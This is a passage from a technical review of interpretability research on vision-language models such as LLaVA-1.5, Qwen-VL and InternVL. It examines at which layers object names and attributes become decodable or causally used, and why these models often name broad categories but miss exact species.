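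This is better evidence for the direction of change than the token maps, because it covers four encoders and needs no language model. But the labels describe what the pictures that activate a neuron most strongly have in common, which is not always what the neuron detects. The method also discards more than half of the neurons and cannot find a category that an early layer represents through a combination of many neurons.

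A linear probe can detect such combinations. In *Canonical Color as a Lens into Concept Decodability in Vision Encoders*, Chen, Frank and Kementchedjhieva (2026) trained probes at every layer of CLIP, SigLIP, DINOv2, MAE and Swin-V2 to identify 708 kinds of object in greyscale pictures. Accuracy improved with depth in all five encoders, so the category becomes easier to decode in later layers even when a probe is trained directly on it.

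The same study complicates the idea that attributes come first. The researchers trained another set of probes to predict each object's typical colour, such as yellow for a banana, from the greyscale pictures. The probe on CLIP's best layer was 41.5% accurate, compared with 14% for always choosing the most common colour. Typical colour and object category tended to become predictable in similar layers. In the later layers of four of the encoders, the predicted colour matched the typical colour of the category probe's predicted object about 55 to 65% of the time.

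A greyscale image of a banana contains no yellow, so the encoder must infer the colour from shape, texture or the category itself. An attribute can therefore be a result of recognising the object, as well as a step towards it. We cannot tell from the token maps whether a patch decodes to "fur" because the encoder has detected a texture or because it has already detected a bear.

### Does the encoder group patches before naming the object?

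Li, Zhao and colleagues use ideas from Gestalt psychology, which studies how people perceive separate elements as a whole, to explain the shift from attributes to names. The encoder receives patches as one long sequence, row by row, so parts of the same object can be far apart. In a photograph of a child skiing, the feet come many positions after the body.

They suggest that attention puts these parts back together. Patches with similar content exchange more information, and nearby patches tend to as well. Knowledge stored in the model's weights then supplies the missing information. In the bear picture, furry patches would combine with each other and with the paws and ears until the model could identify the whole as a bear.

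The account is plausible, but the researchers did not test it by changing the attention. Their argument about nearby patches also relies most on rotary position embeddings, which build the distance between patches into attention, but LLaVA-1.5's encoder doesn't use them.

An older experiment shows that patches need information from one another to represent the correct category, at least in vision transformers trained to classify images. In *Analyzing Vision Transformers for Image Classification in Class Embedding Space*, Vilas, Schaumlöffel and Roig (2023) applied the idea behind the logit lens to these models. They multiplied each patch's vector by the classifier's output matrix and checked how highly the correct category ranked. On average, its rank rose gradually through the layers. In the last layer of ViT-B/32, a 12-layer model, the correct category ranked first for 60.73% of patches.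 When they blocked attention between patches, this fell to 0.12%, close to chance for 1,000 categories.

Such a drastic intervention may damage much more than object recognition, and it doesn't show that patches of the same object combine their attributes. Background patches also contain information about the category. Even after Vilas and colleagues removed every patch that showed the object, the correct category ranked first for 38.68% of the background patches, down from 56.24%. A patch decoded as "zebra" may therefore show only grass, and the encoder may have inferred the category from the background.

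To study grouping directly, Li, Salehi and colleagues (2025), in *Does Object Binding Naturally Emerge in Large Pretrained Vision Transformers?*, trained a probe to judge whether two patches belong to the same object. For patch vectors x and y, it computes

σ(xᵀ W₁ᵀ W₂ y + b)

where σ turns the score into a probability and W₁, W₂ and b are learned. For a large CLIP encoder, the probe reached 82.9% accuracy, against 72.6% for always answering "different". DINOv2-Large reached 90.2% and MAE only 76.3%. The information takes up only a few dimensions of the vectors, which may explain why simple clustering failed for Li, Zhao and colleagues.

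CLIP's accuracy peaked about 65% of the way through the encoder (around layer 15 or 16 of 24). That is close to where attribute words peak in LLaVA's token maps, so the timing fits the Gestalt account. Results from a test picture of three red cars, two of them identical, and a red boat also fit. Early layers of DINOv2-Large grouped patches with similar surfaces, middle layers grouped patches of the same car, and later layers increasingly grouped all the cars together. However, this was only one picture, and the grouping signal correlated only weakly with attention (0.16 to 0.20 in the middle layers).

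Grouping is also less complete than the word "whole" suggests. Singal (2026), in *Emergent Object Binding Has a Finite Spatial Horizon*, used similar probes and found that the estimated probability that two patches belong to the same object falls with the distance d between them:

P(same | d) = a e^(−d/λ) + c

For a large CLIP encoder, the decay length λ was about 7.6 patches and the constant c was about 0.42. The part that depends on distance therefore shrinks to 37% of its starting value at 7.6 patches, and only c remains at long distances. In tests on DINOv2 and DINOv3, accuracy for pairs from the same object fell from 97.5% when the object covered two to four patches to 61.6% when it covered at least 64.

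The constant c seems to reflect category. In the DINO encoders, the probe was 12 to 13 percentage points worse at separating two objects of the same kind than two objects of different kinds. The ear and hind leg of a large bear may therefore be connected because both patches already contain information about "bear". For large objects, at least, the category could come before the grouping, which is the reverse of the Gestalt account.

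Li, Salehi and colleagues shuffled the grouping signal among the patches at layer 18 of DINOv2, then retrained a small network to mark out the area of each category in a picture. The average overlap between the predicted and true areas fell from 44.1% to 39.2%, so the categories became harder to read. But the shuffled part of the vectors may also have contained category information, as the constant c suggests, so the drop doesn't show that the encoder groups patches before it represents categories.

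### When training changes the encoder

LLaVA-1.5 uses CLIP's encoder without further training, so findings about CLIP's encoder also apply to LLaVA-1.5's. Many other vision-language models adjust the encoder during training, which can change where the category can be read. Chen, Frank and Kementchedjhieva compared three encoders before and after such training. Little changed in PaliGemma, a 3-billion-parameter model based on SigLIP, but in Molmo-7B-D and mPLUG-Owl, both based on CLIP, linear probes became much worse at identifying objects from the encoder's vectors.

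The models still had the information. When the researchers probed the visual tokens inside the language model, accuracy recovered much of the way to the original CLIP level. In mPLUG-Owl, most of the recovery had happened by the connector's output, before the language model's first layer. A weak category signal in an encoder like this is therefore poor evidence about whether the language model will receive one.

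## When does the language model know what the object is, and do attributes come first?

The language model in LLaVA-1.5-7B starts with 576 visual tokens that already contain the information the encoder extracted from the image. In an early study of how the language model processes objects, published in October 2024, Neo and colleagues concluded that information about an object stays in the tokens at its location in the image, and that these tokens decode most clearly to the object's name in the later layers. Subsequent research supports the first conclusion, but the timing is less certain because newer methods can decode the name in much earlier layers, and the model seems to use the object's tokens before the layers where the logit lens decodes them best.

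### Where the object's information sits

For their ablation test, Neo and colleagues chose COCO photographs with fewer than four annotated objects, one of which was small and the only one of its kind. After they excluded photographs in which the model could guess the object from the scene, 4,318 remained. The small object took up 12.6 tokens on average. The table shows the share of LLaVA-1.5's correct answers that became wrong when they replaced groups of tokens with an average token.

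| Tokens replaced (average number) | Describing the picture | Yes-or-no question | Open question |
|---|---|---|---|
| The object's own (12.6) | 33.3% | 15.4% | 33.3% |
| The object's own and adjacent ones (33.4) | 71.8% | 51.3% | 86.7% |
| The object's own and two rings around it (60) | 76.9% | 64.1% | 92.2% |
| 40 with the most influence on a "yes" | 48.7% | 35.9% | 50.0% |
| Register tokens (3.1) | 5.1% | 0% | 3.3% |
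| 40 random ones | 2.4% | 0% | 0% |

Most answers stayed correct when only the object's own tokens were replaced, but replacing the adjacent tokens as well cut correct identification by 51 to 87%. The encoder's attention evidently gives the neighbouring tokens enough information to identify a small object. Replacing 40 random tokens made almost no difference, and neither did replacing the register tokens, a few background tokens with unusually long vectors that might have held a summary of the whole image.

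The LLaVA-1.5 figures are less precise than a set of 4,318 photographs suggests. In the first two columns, every percentage except those for random tokens is a multiple of 1/39, so 71.8% probably means 28 photographs out of 39. That would give a 95% confidence interval of roughly 56% to 83%. The open questions came from a separate set of 100 hand-picked photographs. The conclusion is also supported by results from LLaVA-Phi, a related model that lost 83 to 96% of its correct answers when the object's tokens and their neighbours were missing. Its percentages in the first two tests fit larger samples of 1,140 and 488 photographs.

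### When the object's name is clearest

To find out when these tokens begin to resemble the object's name, Neo and colleagues applied the logit lens to 170 photographs of larger objects, which took up about half the picture's width and a third of its height. For each photograph, they found the layer at which the most object patches had the correct name as their top word. On average, this was layer 25.7 of 33, and 23.7% of the object patches had the correct name there. The total of 33 presumably counts the model's input as a layer. In Qwen2-VL-2B, tested on 253 photographs, the averages were layer 25.1 of 29 and 6.5%, although a few patches already had the correct name in early layers.

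The three-quarters of patches scored as misses include some that LLaVA-1.5 did identify. A patch on a person's sweater that decodes to "swe", for example, counts as a miss for "person", even though "sweater" is more specific than the label.

The best layer is also a poor indicator of when the name first appears. If 20% of an object's patches decode to "bear" at layer 12 and 24% do at layer 26, the best layer is 26, even though nearly as many patches already decoded to "bear" at layer 12.

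### How the object's identity reaches the answer

Neo and colleagues used the 100 hand-picked photographs to test when information about an object reaches the last position. They started LLaVA-1.5's answers with "It is a" and blocked the last position from attending to the object's tokens and their neighbours.

Blocking the object's visual tokens in layers 1 to 10 did not reduce the model's performance, and blocking them in layers 5 to 14 reduced it by 1%. The loss was 10% for layers 11 to 20, peaked at 18% for layers 15 to 24, and fell to 11% for layers 21 to 31. Blocking all the other visual tokens instead had its largest effect earlier, with a 12% loss for layers 1 to 10.

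The model kept about two-thirds of its performance even when the direct connection to the object was cut in every layer, so the information must have had another route. Neo and colleagues tested one candidate, the last row of visual tokens, which earlier research had suggested might hold a summary of the picture. Blocking the flow of information into that row had no effect.

The words of the question are a better candidate. Zhang, Yadav and colleagues (2024), in *Cross-modal Information Flow in Multimodal Large Language Models*, studied LLaVA-1.5-13B, which has 40 language-model layers. They used six types of question from GQA, with an average of 920 questions per type, and analysed only those the model answered correctly. After blocking a connection over nine layers, they measured the relative change in the probability of the correct answer,

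change = (p₂ − p₁) / p₁ × 100%

where p₁ is the probability before blocking and p₂ the probability after it. A fall from 0.80 to 0.32 is therefore a change of −60%.

Blocking attention from the last position to the image had almost no effect for most question types. Blocking attention from the last position to the question lowered the answer's probability by up to about 30% for one type, mainly in the middle layers. Information from the image reached the question in two stages. Blocking this transfer at layers 0 to 4 lowered the probability by about 60% on average, and blocking it around layer 10 lowered it by about 21% for four of the six types. The early transfer came mostly from patches outside the relevant objects, and the later transfer came mostly from the objects themselves.

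Zhang and colleagues then applied the logit lens to the last position. The correct answer's probability was near zero in the early layers and rose sharply around the middle of the network, reaching roughly 20 to 70% depending on the type of question. After that, the capitalised form of the word gradually replaced the lowercase form. A logit-lens reading that tracked only "bed" would therefore fall as "Bed" replaced it, even though the object's identity had not changed.

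The two studies seem to disagree about the direct route from the object to the answer, perhaps because they used different kinds of questions. Zhang and colleagues' questions often contain the answer, as in "Which piece of furniture is striated, bed or door?" The model can collect visual evidence at the word "bed" and then compare the two options. In "What is on the bed? It is a", there is no word for the missing object, so the last position may have to take information directly from the object's tokens. Neither study tested this explanation by changing only the wording.

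Captioning uses both routes. In *What's in the Image?*, Kaduri, Bagon and Dekel (2024) asked InternVL2-76B to describe 80 COCO photographs while they blocked different connections. A language model judge then compared the objects in each new caption with those in the original and calculated F1. F1 is only about 0.8 even when an intervention barely changes the caption, because the judge sometimes matches objects inconsistently.

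When Kaduri and colleagues blocked the caption's words from attending to the visual tokens, the caption still reached an F1 of 0.4. The model could only have learned about the picture through the words "describe the image", which had already absorbed information from the visual tokens. When they instead blocked the request from attending to the visual tokens, F1 fell to zero. In their examples, the model denied having access to an image or repeated an apology, even though the caption's words could still attend to the visual tokens.

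The examples also suggest that information about prominent categories can reach the caption through the words of the request, while small objects and details of colour require direct access to the visual tokens. One photograph shows pigeons around a half-eaten bagel and a plastic spoon. When the model had no direct access to the picture, its caption still mentioned a pigeon but left out the bagel and the spoon. For a photograph of a person in a Marine uniform, the caption still described a person with sunglasses but called the white cap black.

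This direct attention to the visual tokens happens mostly in the middle layers. When the researchers allowed access to the visual tokens only in layers 20 to 40, about a quarter of the total, F1 was 0.75 to 0.81, close to the ceiling. For almost 73% of 231 objects, attention from the object's name in the middle layers peaked on the object or within one token of it. Kaduri and colleagues found similar trends in LLaVA-1.5-7B.

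A simpler test on LLaVA-1.5 supports the same conclusion. In *Mitigating Hallucination in Large Vision-Language Models through Aligning Attention Distribution*, Zhao, Zhang and colleagues (2025) masked all visual tokens from a given layer onwards and compared the model's predictions for the next word after "The image depicts a". Masking from an early layer changed the predictions greatly, but masking from a late layer changed them very little. By the late layers, the text positions already contained most of the visual information the model needed.

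These experiments make it unlikely that LLaVA-1.5-7B recognises an object at layer 25.7, the average layer at which the names of the object's tokens are clearest. Blocking those tokens did the most damage earlier, in layers 15 to 24. Much of the later improvement in the names comes after the model has used the tokens.

These results do not establish that the tokens contain a settled category by layer 15. The tokens could pass on information about fur, size and ear shape, and the model could combine these into "bear" at a text position. Blocking attention would have the same effect in either case. Feucht and colleagues' ant-to-iPod edit shows that category information has an effect, but it covered every layer at once, so it does not show at which layer the category is settled.

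### Earlier readings in newer models

A method from November 2026 reads the name much earlier than the logit lens. Banayeeanzade, Hasani and colleagues (2026), in *iLens*, take the vector of one visual token at a chosen layer and run it through all the remaining layers, but block its attention to every other token. With only one token left to attend to, its attention weight is always

e^s / e^s = 1

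whatever its score s. The vector therefore passes through the model's own later computations without gaining anything new from the rest of the picture. The researchers also reduce the influence of the last fifth of the layers, because these increasingly prepare the next word instead of describing the token. They then read the result with the output layer.

For each object, they recorded the first layer at which the correct word was among the top ten for at least one of the object's tokens. They expressed this layer as a percentage of the network's depth and assigned 100% if the word never reached the top ten. The table gives the averages for object names and three kinds of attribute. The names come from COCO photographs, and the colours and shapes come from CLEVR, a set of computer-generated scenes of simple solids. The last column covers a wider range of attributes in photographs from Visual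 Genome.

| Model | Readout | Object name | Colour | Shape | Attributes in photographs |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-VL-8B | Logit lens | 41.0% | 81.0% | 62.6% | 78.2% |
| Qwen3-VL-8B | iLens | 13.7% | 18.5% | 13.0% | 39.8% |
| Qwen3.5-9B | Logit lens | 50.2% | 66.8% | 63.5% | 71.8% |
| Qwen3.5-9B | iLens | 8.9% | 15.7% | 17.7% | 27.9% |
| Qwen3.5-27B | Logit lens | 45.5% | 65.3% | 58.3% | 65.4% |
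| Qwen3.5-27B | iLens | 14.9% | 13.3% | 23.6% | 34.8% |
| InternVL3.5-8B | Logit lens | 26.6% | 71.3% | 71.5% | 52.4% |
| InternVL3.5-8B | iLens | 10.4% | 9.5% | 36.8% | 29.6% |

In these four models, the object's name becomes readable at 27 to 50% of the depth with the logit lens but at 9 to 15% with iLens. So within the first sixth of the language model's layers, at least one of the object's tokens usually contains enough information on its own for the rest of the model to produce the name.

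However, iLens may do some of the disambiguation itself, as a large non-linear probe can, because the remaining layers can turn fur and ear shape into "bear" during the test. iLens therefore shows when the evidence is sufficient, while the logit lens shows a point by which the name is explicit. The model could identify the category anywhere between the two, or the encoder could have done so before the language model began.

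Comparisons between models also depend on the readout used. *Encoded but Unused* concludes that there is no universal layer at which visual information becomes accessible. The study trained a separate VELens classifier for each layer of LLaVA-1.6-7B and Qwen2.5-VL-7B, using 6,074 photographs with labelled objects, colours, materials and shapes. In Qwen2.5-VL-7B, evidence about materials was already strong in early layers, while evidence about colour and the object itself rose sharply near the end. In LLaVA-1.6-7B, evidence about the object grew more gradually.

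The late rise in Qwen2.5-VL-7B looks like late recognition, but VELens measures something looser than choosing the right category. For each token, it ranks the whole vocabulary with the logit lens and computes

score = competing words ranked below the target / all competing words

A colour's score is the share of the other colours in the study that it outranks, so "white" scores 0.8 if it outranks eight of the ten others. An object is instead ranked against every other word in the vocabulary, so "bowl" scores about 0.99 if it ranks 300th among 32,000 words, even if "vase" ranks 299th. The object classifier then learns only to tell tokens inside the object's outline or box from those outside it.

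A model could therefore score well on object evidence without distinguishing a bowl from a vase. It could also score poorly in early layers because the category is not yet readable through the logit lens. The results support the conclusion that there is no universal layer at which these words become readable, but they are weaker evidence that there is none at which the models recognise objects.

Causal tests also differ between models. Deng, Ju and colleagues (2026), in *Causal Probing for Internal Visual Representations in Multimodal Large Language Models*, collected 100 pairs of pictures for each concept, one with it and one without, and averaged the difference between their vectors at the last position:

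v = (1/100) Σ (h_with − h_without)

They then added v for a concept such as "cat" while the model processed another picture, and checked whether the model's text mentioned a cat. At the most effective layer, the text mentioned the added concept 60 to 65% of the time in Qwen2.5-VL-7B, two Qwen3-VL models and two Gemma3 models, and 40% of the time in LLaVA-OneVision-1.5-8B. In Gemma3-4B and Gemma3-27B, the best layer for an object was usually either near the middle or at the very end. Other model families had different patterns.

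Deng and colleagues link the middle peak to visual recognition and the final peak to information that builds up through the network. A simpler explanation for the final peak is that a vector added just before the output layer can directly raise the score of the word "cat" without affecting how the model interprets the picture. So only the middle peak is useful evidence about when a category influences later processing.

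### Do attributes come first?

Inside the language model, attributes do not reliably come first. *Encoded but Unused* gives three examples from LLaVA-1.6-7B, each showing the top word at every layer for five randomly chosen tokens on an object. The tokens on a plate decode to nothing useful until the middle layers, where "plate", "white" and "round" appear together. The tokens on a hat and a bowl decode to "hat" and "bowl" in the earliest layers, and "red" and "glass" appear later.

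Three objects are too few to establish a general order, but the hat and the bowl show that a name can become readable before an attribute. This seems to contradict Li and colleagues, whose token maps shifted from attributes to names with depth in the image encoder of LLaVA-1.5-7B.

The two results concern different parts of the model. A visual token passes through the encoder and the connector before it reaches the language model. If the encoder represented felt, a brim and a red surface in its middle layers and combined them into a representation of a hat in its later ones, "hat" would already be decodable in the language model's first layers, even though attributes came first in the encoder.

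The colour must have come through the encoder, so the later appearance of "red" does not mean that the model has only just detected it. A display of top words leaves out "red" while "hat" ranks first, as happens in the encoder's token maps.

The iLens results cover many more objects and point the same way, at least for photographs. In all four models and with both readouts, object names became readable before Visual Genome attributes. In Qwen3-VL-8B, for example, iLens found names at 13.7% of the depth and attributes at 39.8%. But Banayeeanzade and colleagues took the names and attributes from different pictures, and their averages combine late readings with failures. Suppose 70% of the attributes appeared at 14% of the depth, about when the names did, and the other 30% never appeared. The average would be

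0.7 × 14 + 0.3 × 100 = 39.8

which matches the reported value. A large difference in the averages could therefore arise without any difference in timing among the words that iLens did find.

Attributes may seem to come late in photographs partly because they are harder to read at all. The results for simple colours fit this explanation. In CLEVR's plain scenes, iLens detected colours slightly before it detected COCO object names in Qwen3.5-27B and InternVL3.5-8B, and somewhat after them in the other two models. To settle the order, researchers would need to compare the name and attributes of the same object, each against equally close alternatives. iLens compares names and attributes of different objects, and VELens tests an attribute against a few alternatives but a name against the whole vocabulary.

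LatentLens shows at most a weak version of the encoder's pattern. In the nine models that Krojer and colleagues trained, colour words fell from about 5–6% of the matches in early language-model layers to about 3% in later ones. The share of nouns stayed fairly stable, although it should have grown if names were replacing attributes, as in Li and colleagues' token maps. Words for shapes and textures made up less than 1% of the matches throughout.

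A model may infer an object's colour after recognising the object, as the greyscale test by Chen and colleagues suggests. A colour word that appears before the object's name therefore would not prove that the model used the colour to identify it. Chen and colleagues caution against extending their findings to material, texture or function, which need their own tests.

The timing also differs between attributes. *Knowing Isn't Always Saying* (2026) reports that, in interventions on ten models, colour information had its greatest effect four to eight layers earlier than information about an object's position. This supports treating colour as a comparatively simple feature, but it doesn't show whether colour comes before or after the object's category.

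The prompt can also change the apparent order. *Linguistic Context Recodes Visual Representations in Vision-Language Models* (2026) reports that when a prompt singled out one object in a picture, the visual tokens for that object showed a stronger signal for its shape and colour from the late layers onwards, even when the prompt mentioned neither. This can only happen if the visual tokens have access to the prompt, for instance because the text comes before the picture. In such a setup, a late rise in the signal for "red" may reflect the model's focus on the object rather than when it detects the colour.

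The order at the position where the model writes its answer is a separate question. *Revealing Perception and Generation Dynamics in LVLMs* (Lyu, Cheng and colleagues, 2025) used the logit lens to follow each word of an answer through the layers. Words like "apple" and "object" settled early, while "red" and "brick" kept changing. Identity seems to come first here too, but the model writes each of these words at a different step. Once it has written "a black", the text makes a noun likely, so "apple" may settle early for grammatical reasons.

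An early correct reading does not guarantee a correct answer. In one of their examples, a picture of a black apple, "black" became the top word at about layer 17 and stayed there until the last two layers, when "red" replaced it. Lyu and colleagues observed similar late switches in correct answers, so a change in the final layers is not in itself a sign of hallucination.

### Identity by model and method

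The table below lists the layers at which object identity is readable or used. "Readable" means that a method could find the object's name in the visual tokens. "Used" means that an intervention at those layers affected what the model wrote, though the intervention may have changed either the category itself or the attributes that point to it. Percentages refer to the depth of the language model.

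| Model | Method | Readable or used | Layer | Source |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LLaVA-1.5-7B | Logit lens | Readable | Clearest at layer 25.7 of 33 on average | Neo and colleagues |
| Qwen2-VL-2B | Logit lens | Readable | Clearest at layer 25.1 of 29 on average | Neo and colleagues |
| LLaVA-1.5-7B | Blocking attention from the last position to the object | Used | Largest effect at layers 15 to 24 of 32 | Neo and colleagues |
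| LLaVA-1.5-13B | Blocking attention from the question to the image | Used | Layers 0 to 4 for the wider scene and around layer 10 for the object, of 40 | Zhang and colleagues |
| InternVL2-76B | Limiting access to the visual tokens | Used | Mostly layers 20 to 40, about a quarter of the total | Kaduri and colleagues |
| LLaVA-1.6-7B | VELens at each layer | Readable | Gradual rise | *Encoded but Unused* |
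| Qwen2.5-VL-7B | VELens at each layer | Readable | Sharp rise near the end | *Encoded but Unused* |
| Qwen3-VL-8B | Logit lens and iLens | Readable | First at 41% and 14% on average | Banayeeanzade and colleagues |
| Qwen3.5-9B | Logit lens and iLens | Readable | First at 50% and 9% on average | Banayeeanzade and colleagues |
| Qwen3.5-27B | Logit lens and iLens | Readable | First at 45% and 15% on average | Banayeeanzade and colleagues |
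| InternVL3.5-8B | Logit lens and iLens | Readable | First at 27% and 10% on average | Banayeeanzade and colleagues |
| Gemma3-4B and Gemma3-27B | Adding a category vector at the last position | Used | Peaks near the middle and at the end | Deng and colleagues |

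## Why can a model name the broad kind and miss the exact kind?

A photograph of a house finch is also a photograph of a finch, a bird and an animal. Many of the layer readings described so far used COCO's labels, so a patch on the finch counted as identified once it decoded to "bird". Identifying the bird as a house finch takes further disambiguation, and models fail at this far more often.

The exact kind is harder to name partly because its distinguishing features are few and small. A finch differs from a sparrow mainly in its bill and markings, while a bird differs from a cat in almost every visible way. In a photograph of a garden, the bill may fit inside one of LLaVA-1.5's 14-pixel patches. Exact names are also rarer in training text, since most people would caption the photograph "a bird on a feeder".

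### How far accuracy falls

In *Benchmarking Large Vision-Language Models on Fine-Grained Image Tasks*, Yu, Xie and colleagues (2026) measured how accuracy drops from broad to narrow categories, using 1.01 million questions about 280,000 images. They tested a version of InternVL3 with a 7-billion-parameter language model on CUB, a set of photographs of 200 bird species. The model was right 99.8% of the time when asked whether a photograph showed a bird or an insect, and it chose the right genus, such as albatross or gull, 90.8% of the time. Between species of the same genus, such as the black-footed and the Laysan albatross, accuracy fell to 61.2% on multiple-choice questions and 62.5% on yes-or-no questions, where guessing would give about 50%. GPT-5.4 and Gemini 3.5 Flash also got worse as the categories narrowed.

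At each narrower level, the wrong options are more similar to the right one, so the drop in accuracy reflects both the more specific names and the greater similarity between options. A model tested only on telling house finches from insects could score well even if it couldn't tell house finches from other finches.

The models also have trouble with the attributes that separate species. When choosing from a list, InternVL3 picked the right bill shape for a bird 37.6% of the time and the right tail shape 10.4% of the time. Gemini 3.5 Flash reached 65.7% and 23.5%. Some of these errors may come from unfamiliar terms for bills and tails, but a model that cannot report a bill's shape is unlikely to use it reliably to tell a finch from a sparrow.

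*The LLM Bottleneck* (Tan, Qing and Gong, 2025) tested models on about one million four-choice questions covering every level of six taxonomies. The table gives some of the results for animals from iNaturalist, a large collection of wildlife photographs, and for the birds in CUB. "Exact" is accuracy at the species level, and "full path" is the share of pictures for which the model answered correctly at every level.

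| Model | Animals, exact | Animals, full path | Birds, exact | Birds, full path |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LLaVA-OneVision-7B | 26.5% | 4.5% | 44.2% | 11.5% |
| InternVL3-8B | 35.4% | 11.9% | 50.5% | 25.8% |
| Qwen3-VL-8B | 39.3% | 19.5% | 58.5% | 41.9% |
| Qwen2.5-VL-7B | 41.3% | 19.4% | 65.5% | 43.8% |
| Qwen2.5-VL-72B | 54.2% | 35.7% | 75.0% | 66.4% |
| GPT-4o | 63.8% | 43.0% | 87.3% | 82.0% |

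At the exact level, LLaVA-OneVision-7B scored close to the 25% expected from guessing, so it showed almost no ability to identify the species. The photographs contain enough detail to do so, since BioCLIP 2, an encoder trained specifically on living things, chose the right species for 95.9% of them. The questions are unusually hard, though, because Tan and colleagues picked the three wrong options that SigLIP, a general-purpose encoder, rated most similar to the picture. SigLIP itself scored 12.7%, about half of what guessing would give, and this choice of options probably also lowers the scores of models with similar encoders.

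The full-path scores show that broad names are not always easier than exact ones. A model can recognise an anemone fish but fail to classify it as a vertebrate. Everyday broad words like "bird" are easy, but the questions also cover the phylum or order, which few captions mention.

Labeling errors in the test also lower the scores. *Multimodal Large Language Models as Image Classifiers* (2026) relabeled images from ImageNet, a standard test with 1,000 categories, and asked models to name the object without a list of options. Qwen3-VL's accuracy rose from 68.7% with the original labels to 76.7% with the new ones, and InternVL3.5's rose from 59.2% to 68.2%.

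When models aren't given a list of possible answers, they often name only the broad category. *Specificity-aware reinforcement learning for fine-grained open-world classification* (Angheben, Berasi and colleagues, 2026) tested Qwen2.5-VL-7B on two image collections labelled with the exact car or aircraft model. A language model compared each answer with the label, and almost 75% of the answers were correct but generic, like "dog" for a picture of a Samoyed. *Towards Fine-Grained Recognition with Large Visual Language Models* (2025) introduced FROW, an open-world benchmark built from images and Wikipedia content, as a harder alternative to multiple choice.

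### Is the detail missing from the encoder?

A vision-language model can misname an object that its own encoder classifies correctly. An early study, *Why are Visually-Grounded Language Models Bad at Image Classification?* (Zhang, Unell and colleagues, 2024), compared ten of these models with the encoders inside them. CLIP, the encoder in LLaVA-1.5-7B, classified 74.8% of ImageNet pictures correctly by matching each picture with the category names. LLaVA-1.5-7B named only 22.8% correctly when it answered freely. The best result, 47.6%, came from calculating the probability the model gave to every category name and correcting for how likely each name was without the picture. The study found that the main problem was not the encoder discarding details such as the shape of the bill, which nothing later in the model could recover.

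The free-answer scores exaggerate the gap because an answer counted only if it contained the exact label. LLaVA-1.5-7B scored 0.0% on a set of car pictures whose labels give the make, model and year, so "a red sports car" would have failed. GPT-4 Turbo scored 0.1% on the same pictures, but 58.2% when it was given the list of labels.

A linear probe is a fairer test of what the vectors contain. A probe trained on the average vector from LLaVA-1.5-7B's last language-model layer correctly identified 77.1% of ImageNet pictures and 96.2% of pictures of 102 kinds of flower. A linear classifier trained on CLIP reached 85.2% on ImageNet, so most of the information was still present after the connector and all 32 layers. Tan and colleagues also found that in Qwen2.5-VL-7B, probes placed after the encoder, after the connector and at the last layer performed about equally well, and all of them did better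 than the model's own answers.

The encoder still limits how precisely a model can identify an object. On CUB, Yu and colleagues' linear probe, trained on labelled birds, identified the species from InternVL3's visual features in only 69.4% of pictures. In *Understanding the Fine-Grained Knowledge Capabilities of Vision-Language Models*, Ghosh, Zhang and Schmidt (2026) replaced the CLIP encoder in LLaVA-style models with a larger and better one. Accuracy rose by 4.5 percentage points on fine-grained tests (flowers, pets, food and ImageNet) and by 1.2 points on general visual questions. Without first training the connector alone, the better encoder added only 2.8 points on the fine-grained tests and lowered the general score.

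Yu and colleagues attribute errors on aircraft more strongly to the encoder. Their probe on Qwen2.5-VL's features was only 62.1% accurate, while the model answered 94.8% of the multiple-choice questions correctly. But the probe had to choose among 100 types of aircraft, and the model only had to choose from a short list. The model could hardly have done so well if the encoder had lost the differences between the listed options.

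The comparison is more informative for aircraft photographed from above. LLaVA-1.5-7B answered 60.3% of the multiple-choice questions correctly, while a probe reached 94.8% even though it had to choose among all 27 types rather than from a shorter list. However, the probe was also trained on labelled aerial pictures, which were probably rare in LLaVA's training data.

### Linking the detail to a name

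The model must also learn that a particular combination of bill and plumage goes with the words "house finch". Zhang and colleagues counted how often each ImageNet category appeared in LLaVA-1.5-7B's image-and-text training data. The model was 82.7% accurate for categories mentioned more than 10,000 times and 3.0% accurate for those mentioned fewer than ten times. The rank correlation between frequency and accuracy was 0.76. CLIP's accuracy showed no such correlation with category frequency in LLaVA's data, so the rare categories were not simply harder to see.

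Common names also tend to be broad, and a model would produce broad names by default, so the correlation could overstate the effect of training. Zhang and colleagues got stronger evidence by training only LLaVA's connector on labelled pictures and leaving the encoder and language model unchanged. Accuracy on flowers rose from 5.9% to 97.6%, close to that of a classifier trained directly on CLIP. Training on captions that happened to include the flower's name raised accuracy to 92.0%, so the model did not need training on classification itself.

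The encoder must therefore have provided enough detail, and the language model must have been able to write the names. The experiment cannot separate learning which flower is which from learning to give an exact name instead of "a flower", because both would raise the score.

The connector also loses some detail in ordinary training. Yu and colleagues probed LLaVA's features before and after the connector and found that accuracy on birds fell from 79.8% to 73.2%, with an average loss of 3.4 points over five collections. They suggest that one reason is captions that give only a broad name to an object whose exact kind could be identified. Retraining the connector with exact names raised accuracy on birds to 75.1%. The connector's loss is much smaller than the gap between the accuracy of the probes and that of the model's answers.

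Ghosh and colleagues' results suggest that learning the link requires training the language model too. They tested each vision-language model and its encoder on the same five options, which makes the comparison unusually direct. Molmo scored 68.4% and its CLIP encoder 86.7%, while Qwen2-VL was only 4.6 points behind its encoder. In their own LLaVA-style models, training the language model along with the connector during the captioning stage improved fine-grained accuracy by 5.5 points over training the connector alone, without harming general performance.

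### What the language model knows about taxonomy

Tan and colleagues attribute the problem mostly to the language model. They replaced each picture with the exact name of what it showed and asked, for instance, which phylum an anemone fish belongs to. Errors on this test cannot come from the image encoder. Given the names of the birds in CUB, the language model inside Qwen2.5-VL-7B got the full taxonomic path right for 63.9%, and the one in LLaVA-OneVision-7B for 33.5%. GPT-4o reached 98.8%, so Tan and colleagues do not extend their conclusion to it.

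Probes on the language model's vectors for the category names recovered the taxonomy almost perfectly in the deeper layers of Qwen2.5-VL-7B, although the model's answers did not reflect it. Saying that the models lack the taxonomy is therefore too strong, even for the open ones.

The test also gives the model the exact kind, "anemone fish", and asks for the broad category. A model that says "bird" has the opposite problem, since it has identified the broad category but not the exact one. Someone can recognise a house finch without knowing that it belongs to the order Passeriformes. The text-only errors therefore help explain why full-path scores are so much lower than exact scores, but not why the exact scores are low.

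Training Qwen2.5-VL-7B on questions about plant pictures raised its full-path score on plants by 11.7 points with pictures and by 20.7 points with names alone. Tan and colleagues take the larger gain in text as a further sign that the language model limits the whole system. The pattern didn't hold for birds, where the gains were 2.4 and 2.3 points.

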